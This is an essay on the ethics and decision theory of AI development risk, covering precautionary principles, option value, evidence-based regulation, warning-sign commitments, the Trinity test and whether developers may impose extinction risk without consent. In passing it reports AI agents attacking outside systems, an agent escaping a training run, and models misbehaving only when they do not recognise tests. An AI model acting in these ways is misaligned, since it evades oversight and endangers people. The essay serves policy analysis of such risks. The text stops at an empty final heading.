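The precautionary principle began in environmental policy. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Under this weak form of the principle, a factory owner whose waste may be poisoning a river can't refuse to act merely because nobody has proved it. The principle doesn't settle whether he should fit a filter or close the factory.

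Environmentalists who met at Wingspread in Wisconsin in 1998 called for a stronger form, in which whoever proposes an activity that threatens health or the environment bears the burden of proof. Taken strictly, this means the factory can't open until its owner has shown that the waste is harmless.

The weak form is hard to reject, and it defeats the permissive argument if that argument gives predicted harms no weight until someone observes them. But a company can accept the weak form and keep training its models while testing them and restricting the riskier ones. The strong form would stop frontier training at once, since no developer can show that a superintelligence would be safe.

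The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, objects that the strong form forbids every option. If a government halts AI, some people may die of diseases that AI would have helped to cure, and nobody can prove that they won't. The halt therefore fails the test too, as does any compromise between halting and continuing. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they apply the principle only to the dangers they have in mind. A regulator who delays a good drug, for example, never learns which patients died waiting for it, whereas newspapers report the deaths caused by a lethal drug she approved.

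A supporter of the strong form could answer that the burden falls only on the person who introduces a new danger, as it does on a company that wants to sell a medicine. This gives a definite answer only if we treat causing deaths as worse than failing to prevent them. Many people believe something like that, but it is a separate moral claim, and a lack of evidence about AI does not support it.

### Avoiding the worst outcome

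The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to defend the principle in a 2006 article by limiting when it applies. In his version, we should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a general rule this would be absurd, because it could stop us from going to the shops just because we might be killed on the way. Gardiner would use it only under four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls.

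| Gardiner's condition | Using today's systems | Building a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| We have no reliable probabilities | Partly true, though there is a record of heavy use | True |
| We care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees | Doubtful | Disputed |
| The riskier option could end in something unacceptable | Real harms, but no catastrophe so far | True, since it could end in extinction |
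| The threat is realistic | True of fraud and abuse | Plausible, given the failures of 2026 |

For superintelligence, the second condition matters most. Someone who is young, healthy and comfortable may be content with today's AI and ordinary medical progress, but a woman with a terminal illness is not. By comparing superintelligence to surgery, Bostrom in effect argues that everyone is in her position. Gardiner's principle therefore supports a halt only for people who already thought they had little to gain, and gives the others no reason to change their minds.

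Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires precautions to be proportionate in his 2015 book *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Part of proportionality is consistency, which means judging a precaution by the same standard of plausibility and severity that we use to decide whether to act on a threat. Suppose we act on any threat that has a credible mechanism leading to catastrophe. If a precaution could itself lead to catastrophe by a credible mechanism, we can't use the principle to recommend it. Among the precautions that pass this test, Steel prefers the less costly.

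Adding a threshold answers Sunstein's objection, because the rule no longer forbids everything. It would probably allow a two-year halt to frontier training. Patients might lose cures, which is a serious harm, but it is hard to see a credible way for a short halt to kill a large share of humanity. The rule might not allow a permanent worldwide ban, since governments might have to enforce it by threatening one another with war. If secure testing would remove the danger as effectively as a halt, Steel's preference for the less burdensome measure would favour testing. The dispute is then over what counts as a credible route to catastrophe.

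### When a possibility deserves attention

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has studied arguments from mere possibility, in which people reject an action because it might lead to a disaster. Such arguments are easy to make, because almost anything might lead to a disaster. He proposes checking whether an equally good argument supports the opposite conclusion. A new model might help somebody design a virus, but it might also help somebody design the vaccine, and if we know nothing more, the two possibilities cancel out. We should also ask whether the same disaster could happen if we didn't go ahead.

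Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* that general intelligence may itself be hazardous, but his evidence is weak. He notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already face dangers of their own making. If so, even a well-aligned AI would inherit the problem, and Klotz concludes that people who build such AI have a duty of caution, though he does not say they should abandon the research. But intelligence can also protect a species, since only an intelligent one could deflect an asteroid. Humans are the only example we have, so we can't tell whether intelligence shortens a species' life or prolongs it.

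The argument about misaligned agents is stronger because it describes a mechanism, and agents in 2026 carried out an early part of it when they broke into other organisations' systems. The opposite hope, that a superintelligence would protect us from other dangers, also rests on a mechanism, so the two possibilities partly offset each other. Hansson gives extra weight to a possible harm if it is unlike anything before, has no clear limits in space or time, or disturbs a complex system. Software that can be copied around the world in minutes fits that description. His tests suggest that extinction by AI, unlike most imaginable disasters, is worth investigating, though they don't produce a probability.

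The transhumanist philosopher Max More reversed the burden of proof in the mid-2000s with his proactionary principle. Transhumanists favour using technology to overcome human limits, and More argued that people should be free to innovate. Anyone who wants to restrict them must justify the restriction with science instead of popular fears, and must count the benefits that would be lost. The history of X-rays gives his view some support. X-rays burned and killed several of the people who first worked with them, so they would have failed the Wingspread test, but doctors learned to use them more safely and they have since saved an enormous number of lives.

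Medicine could learn from those mistakes because they killed only a few people. More's rule suits technologies whose errors people can correct, and nobody can correct an extinction. His principle also shares a weakness with the one it opposes. Both assign the burden of proof, and that settles the question in advance when neither side can prove its case, because the side with the burden loses. Criminal courts put the burden on the prosecution because they think it worse to jail an innocent person than to free a guilty one. To assign it for AI, we would need to know whether it is worse to go ahead wrongly or to wait wrongly, and that depends partly on which mistake people could undo.

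### What waiting buys

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that irreversibility matters even to someone who isn't averse to risk. If you leave an ancient forest standing, you can still fell it next year, after learning more about what lives there, but you can't undo felling it now. Keeping a choice open until you know more therefore has value, now called option value, which a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out.

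Suppose an AI system would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but launching it has an 8% chance of causing a single loss of 200. The units are arbitrary.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 10 − (8% × 200) | 4 |
| Wait one period, learn whether it is safe, and build only if it is | 92% × 10 | 9.2 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, then build | 10 − (8% × 200) | −6 |
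| Wait one period, learn nothing, then decide not to build | 0 | 0 |

In this example, building now is a reasonable bet if the only alternative is never to build. Waiting and learning is worth more than twice as much as building now, even though it gives up all of the first period's benefit, because it removes the chance of losing 200. Waiting without learning is worth nothing. The danger is just as great in the second period, but less time is left to enjoy the benefits, so the best choice by then is not to build.

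Real tests are imperfect. If a test catches a share s of dangerous systems and never flags a safe one, waiting for the result and building only if the system passes is worth 15.2s − 6. That is better than building now only if the test catches at least 66% of dangerous systems. The dangerous model in the earlier example misbehaved in nine out of ten tests it did not recognise as tests and in none of those it did. If it recognised more than about 27% of tests, waiting for a single test would be worse than building now. A delay is therefore worth little if developers spend it running tests that their models can recognise.

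The answer also depends on how long the benefits last. If they lasted nine periods, building now would be slightly better than waiting, because even a dangerous system would keep producing 10 a period after it had done its damage. But if the disaster also ended the benefits, as extinction would, waiting to learn would be better however long they would otherwise have lasted.

All this depends on people still being able to build AI later, and some people fear that a halt would become permanent. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely. She compares them to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations are unlikely to forget about it. She is probably right about humanity as a whole, but people who die during a delay will never benefit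 from AI built afterward.

### Learning from time or learning from use

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to how fast an economy should adopt AI. In its model, each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. A disaster may be coming, and if it strikes, some of the industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming. The best plan is therefore to start with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows.

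One illustrative model starts with a 20% chance that AI will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The damage would be worth one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries that had adopted AI would be unable to stop using it. Under the model's rule for updating beliefs, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. In the model, full adoption should take about 40 years if AI adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth, and almost 60 years if it adds 1.8 points.

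In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a more productive technology should spread more slowly, because they assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. A short delay also matters less when future growth will be fast. In industries where a disaster would do less damage than the value of what the technology produces, a more productive technology should spread faster. Unregulated companies would adopt the technology too early in this model, because they consider only the damage they would bear themselves.

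Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, identified the assumption behind this advice. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about harms as time passes, however little anyone uses AI, which Gans calls "lab learning". A country that didn't use AI for twenty years would be just as reassured as one that had used it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity, and argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. In Gans's own model, people discover a harm only if they use the technology, and the more they use it, the more likely they are to discover it.

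Suppose, with invented numbers, that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 per period but has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 30. The expected result for a single period is a loss of 0.5, so if people could learn nothing from using AI, they should not use it. But if full use reveals the harm and people can then stop, it is worth trying. They accept an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period for a 65% chance of gaining 10 in the second, which gives an expected total gain of 6. If they could not stop, using AI everywhere would be a mistake, and the best first step would be to use it in a little under half of the possible cases.

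Gans compares each situation with one where people cannot learn. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI on present evidence, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn about harm | If they can stop using AI | If they cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| By using it | Adopt faster | Optimists adopt more slowly, and pessimists may adopt faster |
| In a laboratory, over time | No change | Optimists adopt more slowly, pessimists do not change |

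Gans's assumption is more realistic for many ordinary harms. Laboratory tests can show whether a chatbot answers maths questions correctly, but not whether pupils lose motivation once everyone in the class has one. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* proposes small-scale experiments as an alternative to a pause, so that people can identify harms while they can still limit the damage. That is a sensible policy for schools and offices, and it supports continued use of today's systems.

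Neither model fits extinction. Gans's regulator survives the harm and can then stop it, and Gans is mainly concerned with harms that have precedents, such as lost jobs and cyberattacks. Acemoglu and Lensman's disaster also leaves behind an economy that can partly switch back. Using a superintelligence to find out whether it is dangerous could be fatal, but nobody would learn anything by waiting unless researchers made use of the time. Even laboratory work is not clearly separate from use, as Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 showed. The most useful evidence would come from studying weaker systems under secure conditions, provided that the findings apply to stronger ones.

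### The evidence dilemma

The International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, first appeared in January 2025. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act early on thin evidence, their measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden advance in AI may leave them no time to protect anyone.

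Some people think governments should accept the risk of waiting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science when he vetoed the safety bill SB 1047 in 2024. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, wanted new rules only once researchers understood AI's "marginal risk", the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made the more careful claim that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

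There are good reasons to wait. Researchers can sometimes measure how much risk AI adds, as they did when they compared novices who had chatbots with novices who had only the internet. A law that targets the wrong danger costs money and can be hard to repeal, and the public may lose patience with regulation before the actual danger appears.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding evidence first can prevent people from gathering it. Companies hold much of the information governments need, so a government that waits for evidence is relying on companies to volunteer it. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to let engineers write down the dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer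 could use the documents in court.

Casper and colleagues resolve part of the dilemma by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutritional information is a process rule. Ignorance can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to introduce process rules sooner. The paper lists 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, risk assessments by outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If a registration rule covers too many companies, some of them fill in forms unnecessarily. In February 2025 the United Kingdom and the United States each had only one of the 15 fully in place, a government institute that studies AI.

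Their argument from history is weaker. They quote a doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 that it should not act on tobacco without reasonably positive evidence, and show how much he sounds like opponents of AI regulation. But people also asked for better evidence about saccharin, and that evidence cleared it. They also note that five of the seventeen authors on Bommasani's article had company ties that the original article did not disclose. Readers should know about those ties, but they don't make the article's argument wrong.

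The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because Bommasani's standard applies to heavy commitments and most of the process rules are light. They still disagree about halting frontier training, which is a heavy, substantive rule that the case for process rules does not cover. Casper himself supports a pause, as he says in an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. But he worries less about extinction than about a few companies holding extreme power and leaving the public unable to do much for itself.

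### Stopping at a warning sign

A developer can continue its work but commit to stopping if a particular warning sign appears. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments of this kind. They promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

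A promise to stop development if a warning sign appears can appeal to people who disagree about AI. An optimist expects that the sign will never appear, so she thinks the promise will hardly restrict her, while a pessimist expects the promise to stop the project in time. Meanwhile, everyone keeps the benefits of the systems that have not shown the sign.

The promise protects people only if the sign appears before the catastrophe, somebody notices it and the company then stops. The events of 2026 give reasons to doubt each step. A system that hides its faults until it is powerful might give no sign. OpenAI overlooked early signs of the Hugging Face attack and, by California's account, was slow to stop the run that an agent escaped from in September. A company also has a strong incentive to explain a warning away. Someone in 2022 might well have named "hundreds of AI agents jointly attack an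 outside company" as a reason to stop. After it happened, people could correctly point out that the exercises were faulty and the damage small.

A company that wants its promise to be believed should therefore write down in advance which sign would trigger it, and let an outsider judge whether that sign has appeared. One possible sign comes from Christiano (2026), who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to lead safety work at the US government's main AI agency. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says the Hugging Face attack developed much as an AI takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take full control. An agent that did treat people as obstacles would be a more specific trigger than "severe risk".

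Christiano, though, thinks developers should probably slow down now rather than wait until more is known, and not speed up until they have the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. A plan to stop when danger appears works only if developers are able to stop, so they should check that they can before they go ahead. This is a good argument for slowing down even if you doubt his estimate that building AI as fast as possible would carry about a 50% chance of an AI takeover.

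### If the answers come too late

Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, doubts that waiting for evidence will work. Irving was chief scientist at AISI and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He believes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine whether humanity survives. He puts the chance of extinction at 50%, a rough figure that he says reflects how many of the basic disputes about AI are still open. He expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

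If Irving is right, a company can't justify continuing by promising to stop when the danger is proved, because the proof will not arrive in time. But his claim also seems to undermine waiting. In the two-period example, waiting without learning was worth nothing and building at once was worth 4. On its own, the claim that nobody will learn the answer supports either building now or never building, depending on the size of the risk. Building at once in that example is worth more than nothing only if the chance of disaster is below 10%, and at Irving's 50% it is worth −80. His case for a pause therefore relies on the 50% figure, which is too weak to support his conclusion if it only means that nobody knows.

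Irving's claim better supports a pause if "too late" depends on how fast companies develop AI. Suppose researchers would need 15 years to settle the disputes, and companies are five years from building a superintelligence. At that pace researchers would finish ten years too late, but a ten-year pause would let them finish in time.

A pause could also make AI safer without settling whether it was dangerous to begin with. In the two-period example, waiting is better than building now if it cuts the chance of disaster from 8% to below 3%, even if nobody ever learns which systems would have failed. In Bostrom's timing model, waiting is better for the same reason, but only while safety is improving fast enough. So people who call for a pause need to explain what researchers would do with the time. If researchers made no progress on safety and settled no disputes about the danger, a temporary pause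 would postpone the benefits as well as the danger.

*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes a similar-sounding claim, that nobody may know when smarter-than-human AI is coming until it is too late for governments to respond. But it is uncertain only about the date. It says we already know that such AI would be lethal, which Irving treats as unresolved. Readers who share that certainty don't need to wait for evidence of danger, but the difficulty of predicting the date won't persuade readers who don't share it.

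### The Trinity test

Scientists have gone ahead before despite a theoretical doubt about humanity's survival. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, setting off a reaction that would burn up the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this was extremely unlikely. The Manhattan Project exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test.

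Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They found that the heated air would lose energy faster than the reactions could supply it, even if nitrogen was far more reactive than anyone expected. The margin shrank as the temperature rose, to a factor of about 1.6 at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could reach. They warned that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended further work.

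A defender of AI could cite the Trinity test as a case in which experts considered a fear of total catastrophe, judged it unrealistic and were right to proceed. If they had insisted on certainty, they could never have tested the bomb. They tried to show that the disaster would not happen, and largely succeeded, rather than simply placing the burden of proof on those who feared it.

Developers of AI cannot yet do the same. Teller's fear was about one physical process, and physicists knew enough to compare the energy it would gain with the energy it would lose. There is no similar calculation for whether a superintelligence would turn on people, and passing tests is a poor substitute if the model can distinguish them from ordinary use. Trinity is therefore a better precedent for asking developers for an argument that other experts can check than for letting them proceed without one.

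The good outcome in 1945 does not show that the physicists' margin of safety was large enough, either. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of 15 million, because a form of lithium that they had assumed would contribute little took part in the reaction. The explosion spread fallout over inhabited islands in the Pacific. The 1946 report had warned of this general kind of error, saying that the air might burn in some way the physicists had not considered. They were right that the 1945 bomb would not ignite the air, but when it went off in New Mexico, hardly anyone outside the project knew that they had considered the possibility.

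## May developers impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it?

The physicists at Trinity accepted a tiny risk that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, and they consulted almost no one outside the project. They were right that it wouldn't, but a farmer in Peru could still have objected that the decision wasn't theirs to make. Similarly, a surgeon who operates on a woman after she has refused wrongs her even if he saves her life. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery leaves out this objection, because surgical patients have normally consented.

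The taxi driver who wants to jump the rising drawbridge asks his passengers first, but Häggström points out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has asked "very few or perhaps none" of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. Altman, like the driver, would die if the worst happened, but sharing the danger doesn't entitle either of them to choose it for others. If the driver jumped without asking and landed safely, his passengers would have good reason to be furious even though they had saved five minutes.

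### Wronged but not harmed

A man finds a stranger asleep, puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at her head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. He has not harmed her in either sense, since she is in no bad state and is no worse off than she would otherwise have been, but he has clearly wronged her. A passer-by could have stopped him by force, and a court could send him to prison.

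Some philosophers explain this by saying that exposure to a risk is itself a harm. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* argues that three defenses of that idea all fail, whether risk is subjective or objective. A simpler explanation is that the sleeper has a right that nobody gamble with her life. If so, a company that took a one-in-six chance of killing everyone would act wrongly even if everyone survived, and building a superintelligence could have been wrong even if it turned out well.

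Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for his defence of individual rights, asked in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* how small the chance of killing someone must be before taking that chance no longer violates her rights. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, notes that most of us would condemn driving that has a one in ten chance of running over a pedestrian, but accept a chance of one in a billion. If people had a right not to be put at any risk, nobody would be allowed to drive, light a fire or keep a dog.

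Judith Thomson, another philosopher of rights, described a case in which she turns on her stove and, through a freak accident, causes her neighbour's death. She claimed that she ought not to have caused the death but was permitted to turn on the stove. Critics reply that if she was permitted to turn on the stove, she did nothing she ought not to have done. On both views, turning on the stove is acceptable because the danger is so remote, but neither sets a limit on how much danger is acceptable. Steigleder complains in *Risk and Rights* that philosophers have produced little more than sketches of which risks are compatible with people's rights.

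### What makes driving acceptable

One proposal is that a risk violates nobody's rights if it falls below some threshold. Regulators already use thresholds like this. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which oversees dangerous industries, treats one in 10,000 a year as roughly the highest risk of death that an industry may impose on a member of the public, and one in a million a year as low enough to need little further attention. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction by AI works out at about one in 20,000 a year, which is below the first threshold but fifty times the second. Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year, a hundred times the first threshold.

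These limits are meant for people who live near sites such as chemical works. The same regulator has a separate limit of one in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. If that limit shrank in proportion to the number of victims, the limit for eight billion deaths would be one in 800 billion a year, far below the natural risk of extinction. A threshold might therefore permit AI development on the lowest risk estimates if we consider each person's risk separately, but forbid it on all of them if we consider how many people could die together.

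Whatever the threshold, it matters how likely the people taking the risk believe the harm to be. A man who pulls the trigger of a gun he thinks is loaded acts worse than one who has good reason to think it is empty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-wide disaster at 10% to 25%. A developer who believes this can't defend himself by saying that the risk is as remote as that of an accident with a stove.

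A second proposal is to compensate the people put at risk. The philosopher David McCarthy argues in *Morality and Risk* that we have a right that others not impose risks on us, but that many such acts are permissible if the person imposing the risk compensates whoever bears it. One important form of compensation is a promise to pay if the harm occurs, which is roughly what a driver's insurance provides. But Nozick noticed that, even in ordinary cases, people would live in fear if others could do anything to them and pay afterwards.

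Nobody would be left to give or receive compensation after extinction, so a company would have to compensate people in advance. Paying everyone even £1,000 would total £8 trillion, and most people would refuse that amount for a 10% risk of death. A defender could say that companies compensate people with free chatbots now and perhaps cures later. But people who decline the chatbots still bear the risk, so the arrangement is less like a purchase than like taking something without permission and leaving some money for it.

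Hansson, who studied arguments from mere possibility, argues that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed. This explains driving better, because drivers endanger one another but can all get to work, the shops and the hospital. A factory that poisons one village to enrich a distant city would fail this test, however rich the city became, because the villagers would not benefit.

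Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, recommends sorting people by whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or decide about it, and looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Today's chatbots come fairly close to passing this test, because most of the people who run a small risk of being cheated by a scammer with a language model can use one themselves, often free. Superintelligence has a harder time passing. Everyone would be exposed to it, but a few executives decide whether to build it, and success could make them enormously rich. A herder in Chad has no say, and she will benefit only if somebody brings her any cures it produces. Doctors have been able to cure tuberculosis since the middle of the last century, yet it still kills more than a million people a year. To satisfy Hansson, a company would have to commit itself, before it took the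 risk, to sharing the gains in a way that the herder's government could enforce.

### A million children

The contractualist philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is right only if we could justify it to each person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and never add them up, so they would save one woman's life rather than spare any number of people a headache. This view seems to suit someone who thinks that a company can't justify what it does to individuals by showing that total benefits exceed total harms. But most acts only risk harming people, and contractualists disagree about whether to judge those acts by each person's prospects beforehand (the ex ante approach) or by how people fare in the end (the ex post approach).

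In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante approach with a case that Rüger (2018) sets out and criticises in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. In his example, a virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them, and we have to choose which vaccine to use. The first three vaccines in the table are Frick's, and the fourth is an addition whose risk resembles the risk of extinction.

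| Vaccine | What it does | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child, but paralyses one of each child's legs | 0 |
| 2 | Gives each child, separately, a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying | 1,000 |
| 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed, but is useless for 1,000 whose names we know | 1,000 |
| 4 | Has a 99.9% chance of saving every child unharmed and a 0.1% chance of failing for all of them | 1,000 |

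Suppose full health is worth 10 to a child, life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives each child 8 for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives each child an expected 9.99. On the ex ante approach, we should choose Vaccine 2, because we can justify the choice to every child, including those who die, as the best one for her as far as anyone knew. We can't say that to the thousand named children under Vaccine 3, so Frick prefers Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. On the ex post approach, Vaccine 2 is no better than Vaccine 3. With a million separate chances of failure, some child is practically certain to die, and her complaint about dying is stronger than any other child's complaint about a paralysed leg. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but changed his mind, crediting Frick's argument.

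Each child has the same prospects under Vaccine 4 as under Vaccine 2, so on the ex ante approach the two are equally good. The ex post objection to Vaccine 2 was that somebody would die, but with Vaccine 4 probably nobody will. If we discount complaints by the chance that anyone will have them, Vaccine 4 is easier to justify than Vaccine 2, even though only Vaccine 4 could leave no child alive. If we don't discount them, we must reject Vaccine 4, along with nearly everything else that could conceivably kill someone.

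One point in favor of a shared risk is that no child survives while others bear the harm. But a theory that counts only personal complaints has trouble explaining why it would be especially bad for everyone to die together. A contractualist can explain part of this. A mother who dies in an extinction also loses her children and everything she hoped to leave behind, so her complaint is stronger than if she had died alone. But people who would never be born have no complaint, so anyone who thinks their absence matters needs another theory.

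Rüger's main objection is that the ex ante approach gives too much weight to ignorance. In a hypothetical case, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose whether he shoots at the weakest box, killing the hostage inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that lower their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weakest box, both kinds of contractualist will tell you to save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a one in 26 chance of being in the weakest one. Each then has an expected well-being of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weakest box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante approach you should let him kill the hostage in the weakest box. Rüger finds no reason why it should matter whether the boxes are opaque.

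The objection applies to harms from AI that fall short of extinction. Suppose a chatbot helps most teenagers a little but badly harms a few. A company that doesn't know which teenagers will be harmed can say the chatbot is in each one's interest. It loses that defence once it finds out, so it has a reason not to investigate. Frick partly avoids this problem because he allows the defence only if learning more would cost more than we can fairly expect people to spend. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under. On that view, people who live for years under a threat of extinction have a complaint even if the extinction never happens.

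### The old woman and the child

Extinction would kill everyone, but it would not cost everyone the same. Suppose that a successful superintelligence would leave every person with 100 more years to live, whatever their age, and that a failed one would kill them all at once. If x is the risk of failure, building it raises the life expectancy of a person who has y years left when

(1 − x) × 100 > y

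| Years left without superintelligence | Building it raises life expectancy if the risk is below | Change in life expectancy at a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 42 years longer |
| 40 | 60% | 10 years longer |
| 70 | 30% | 20 years shorter |

At a risk of 50%, building the system is in the interest of an old woman with 8 years left to live but not of a child with 70, so a company can't truthfully tell both that it is acting in their interest. Below 30%, it can truthfully say this to everyone in the table, and Frick's reasoning about Vaccine 2 would support building the system if the only alternative were never to build it.

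The ex ante approach might even support building it at a 50% risk. The child would lose 20 years in expectation if the company went ahead, but the old woman would miss out on 42 if it didn't, and contractualists give priority to the stronger complaint. The child's complaint is stronger only when the risk exceeds 61%. Many people will find this hard to accept, because the woman is asking for a benefit while the child is asking not to be put at risk.

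A risk can be in everybody's interest without everybody having agreed to it. If someone sells your house without asking you, for twice what it is worth, you gain money but can still report the sale to the police as a crime.

### Who would have to say yes?

If AI developers needed consent from each person they endangered, as doctors need it from each patient, anyone on Earth could veto their work, and somebody certainly would. Häggström accepts that such a rule would stop large projects of every kind, including those that made the modern world rich. He also reports Hansson's view that anything weaker shouldn't be called informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". He concludes that the medical standard doesn't suit engineering on this scale, and that developers should instead need democratic approval from well-informed voters, in elections where the risk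 from AI is a central issue.

In a later essay, Häggström asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds a superintelligence. The 2025 paper on an international agreement quotes a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it is safe.

A majority can approve a risk without the consent of everyone exposed to it. If two of the taxi's three passengers voted to jump the gap, the driver would still be gambling with the life of the third. But elected governments impose deadly risks on people who voted against them. When a government raises the speed limit, it can expect more people to die on the roads, and few of us think it has violated the rights of those who opposed the change. The risk of extinction differs because opponents of a higher speed limit can campaign to lower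 it again, and no later vote could reverse an extinction.

No election covers the whole world. The leading AI companies are mostly American, and Americans are about 4% of humanity. Roughly three in ten people are under 18 and can't vote in almost any country, though they have the most years to lose. Porter and Gibbons, in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, doubt that democracy always minimises existential risk, so a vote could make a launch more legitimate without making it safer. These are reasons to think a vote would not be enough, but they don't give a company the right to decide by itself.

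Supporters of AI can argue that nobody voted on the printing press, electricity or the car. That is a good answer to anyone who thinks inventors always need permission, and it covers today's chatbots well. But the public got its say on cars later, when governments had seen what cars could do and brought in driving tests, speed limits and seat belts. They could also have banned cars if the deaths had seemed too many. If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve or reject it. The Trinity nuclear test, which also went ahead without a vote, is a closer precedent, but the fact that scientists took such a risk without asking does not show that they were entitled to take it.

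People do not consent to the risk by using a company's products. A student who asks a chatbot to check her essay has not agreed to the construction of a superintelligence, and cancelling her account would not make her any safer from one.

### The people who die waiting

A more serious reply is that delay also harms people who never agreed to it. Some of the people who die each day might have lived if superintelligence had come sooner. If it is wrong to impose death on people without their consent, delay seems wrong too.

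Many people would say that killing is worse than letting die. A surgeon may not take a healthy man's kidney by force to save a dying stranger, even though the stranger has not agreed to die without one. By the same reasoning, sick people have a strong claim to our help, but they cannot demand that we risk everyone else's life to provide it.

A developer who holds back can reasonably say that he is merely allowing harms that AI might have prevented. This defence is weaker for a government that forces developers to stop, because the government is blocking a possible rescue. If you hold on to a swimmer who is trying to reach a drowning child, you can't say that you merely let the child drown. But suppose the rescuer has a speedboat, and the quickest way to the child is through a crowd of bathers. A lifeguard may stop him if he is likely to kill several of them, but not if the danger is negligible.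 The difference between doing and allowing harm therefore doesn't settle whether a government may halt AI, which again depends on the size of the risk.

Deaths from delay still matter despite the difference. About 0.8% of humanity dies each year. If a superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths from its first day, which is a generous assumption, postponing it by a year would prevent more deaths than it allowed only if the delay cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Someone who thinks that causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one would need a cut of only about 0.08 points to favor the delay. The rough guess discussed earlier, that a year's delay cuts the risk by one point, would justify the delay on either view, but a guess of half a point would justify it only if causing a death is worse than allowing one.

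The philosopher Tomi Francis takes a position between counting deaths this way and the contractualist focus on individuals. He thinks many serious harms can together outweigh a slightly more serious one, but no number of trivial harms can. He argues that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to a great many people rather than the certainty of the same harm to a few. If he is right, someone can want to delay AI while still caring about the patients who will die in the meantime and giving their deaths full weight.

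### What the polls asked

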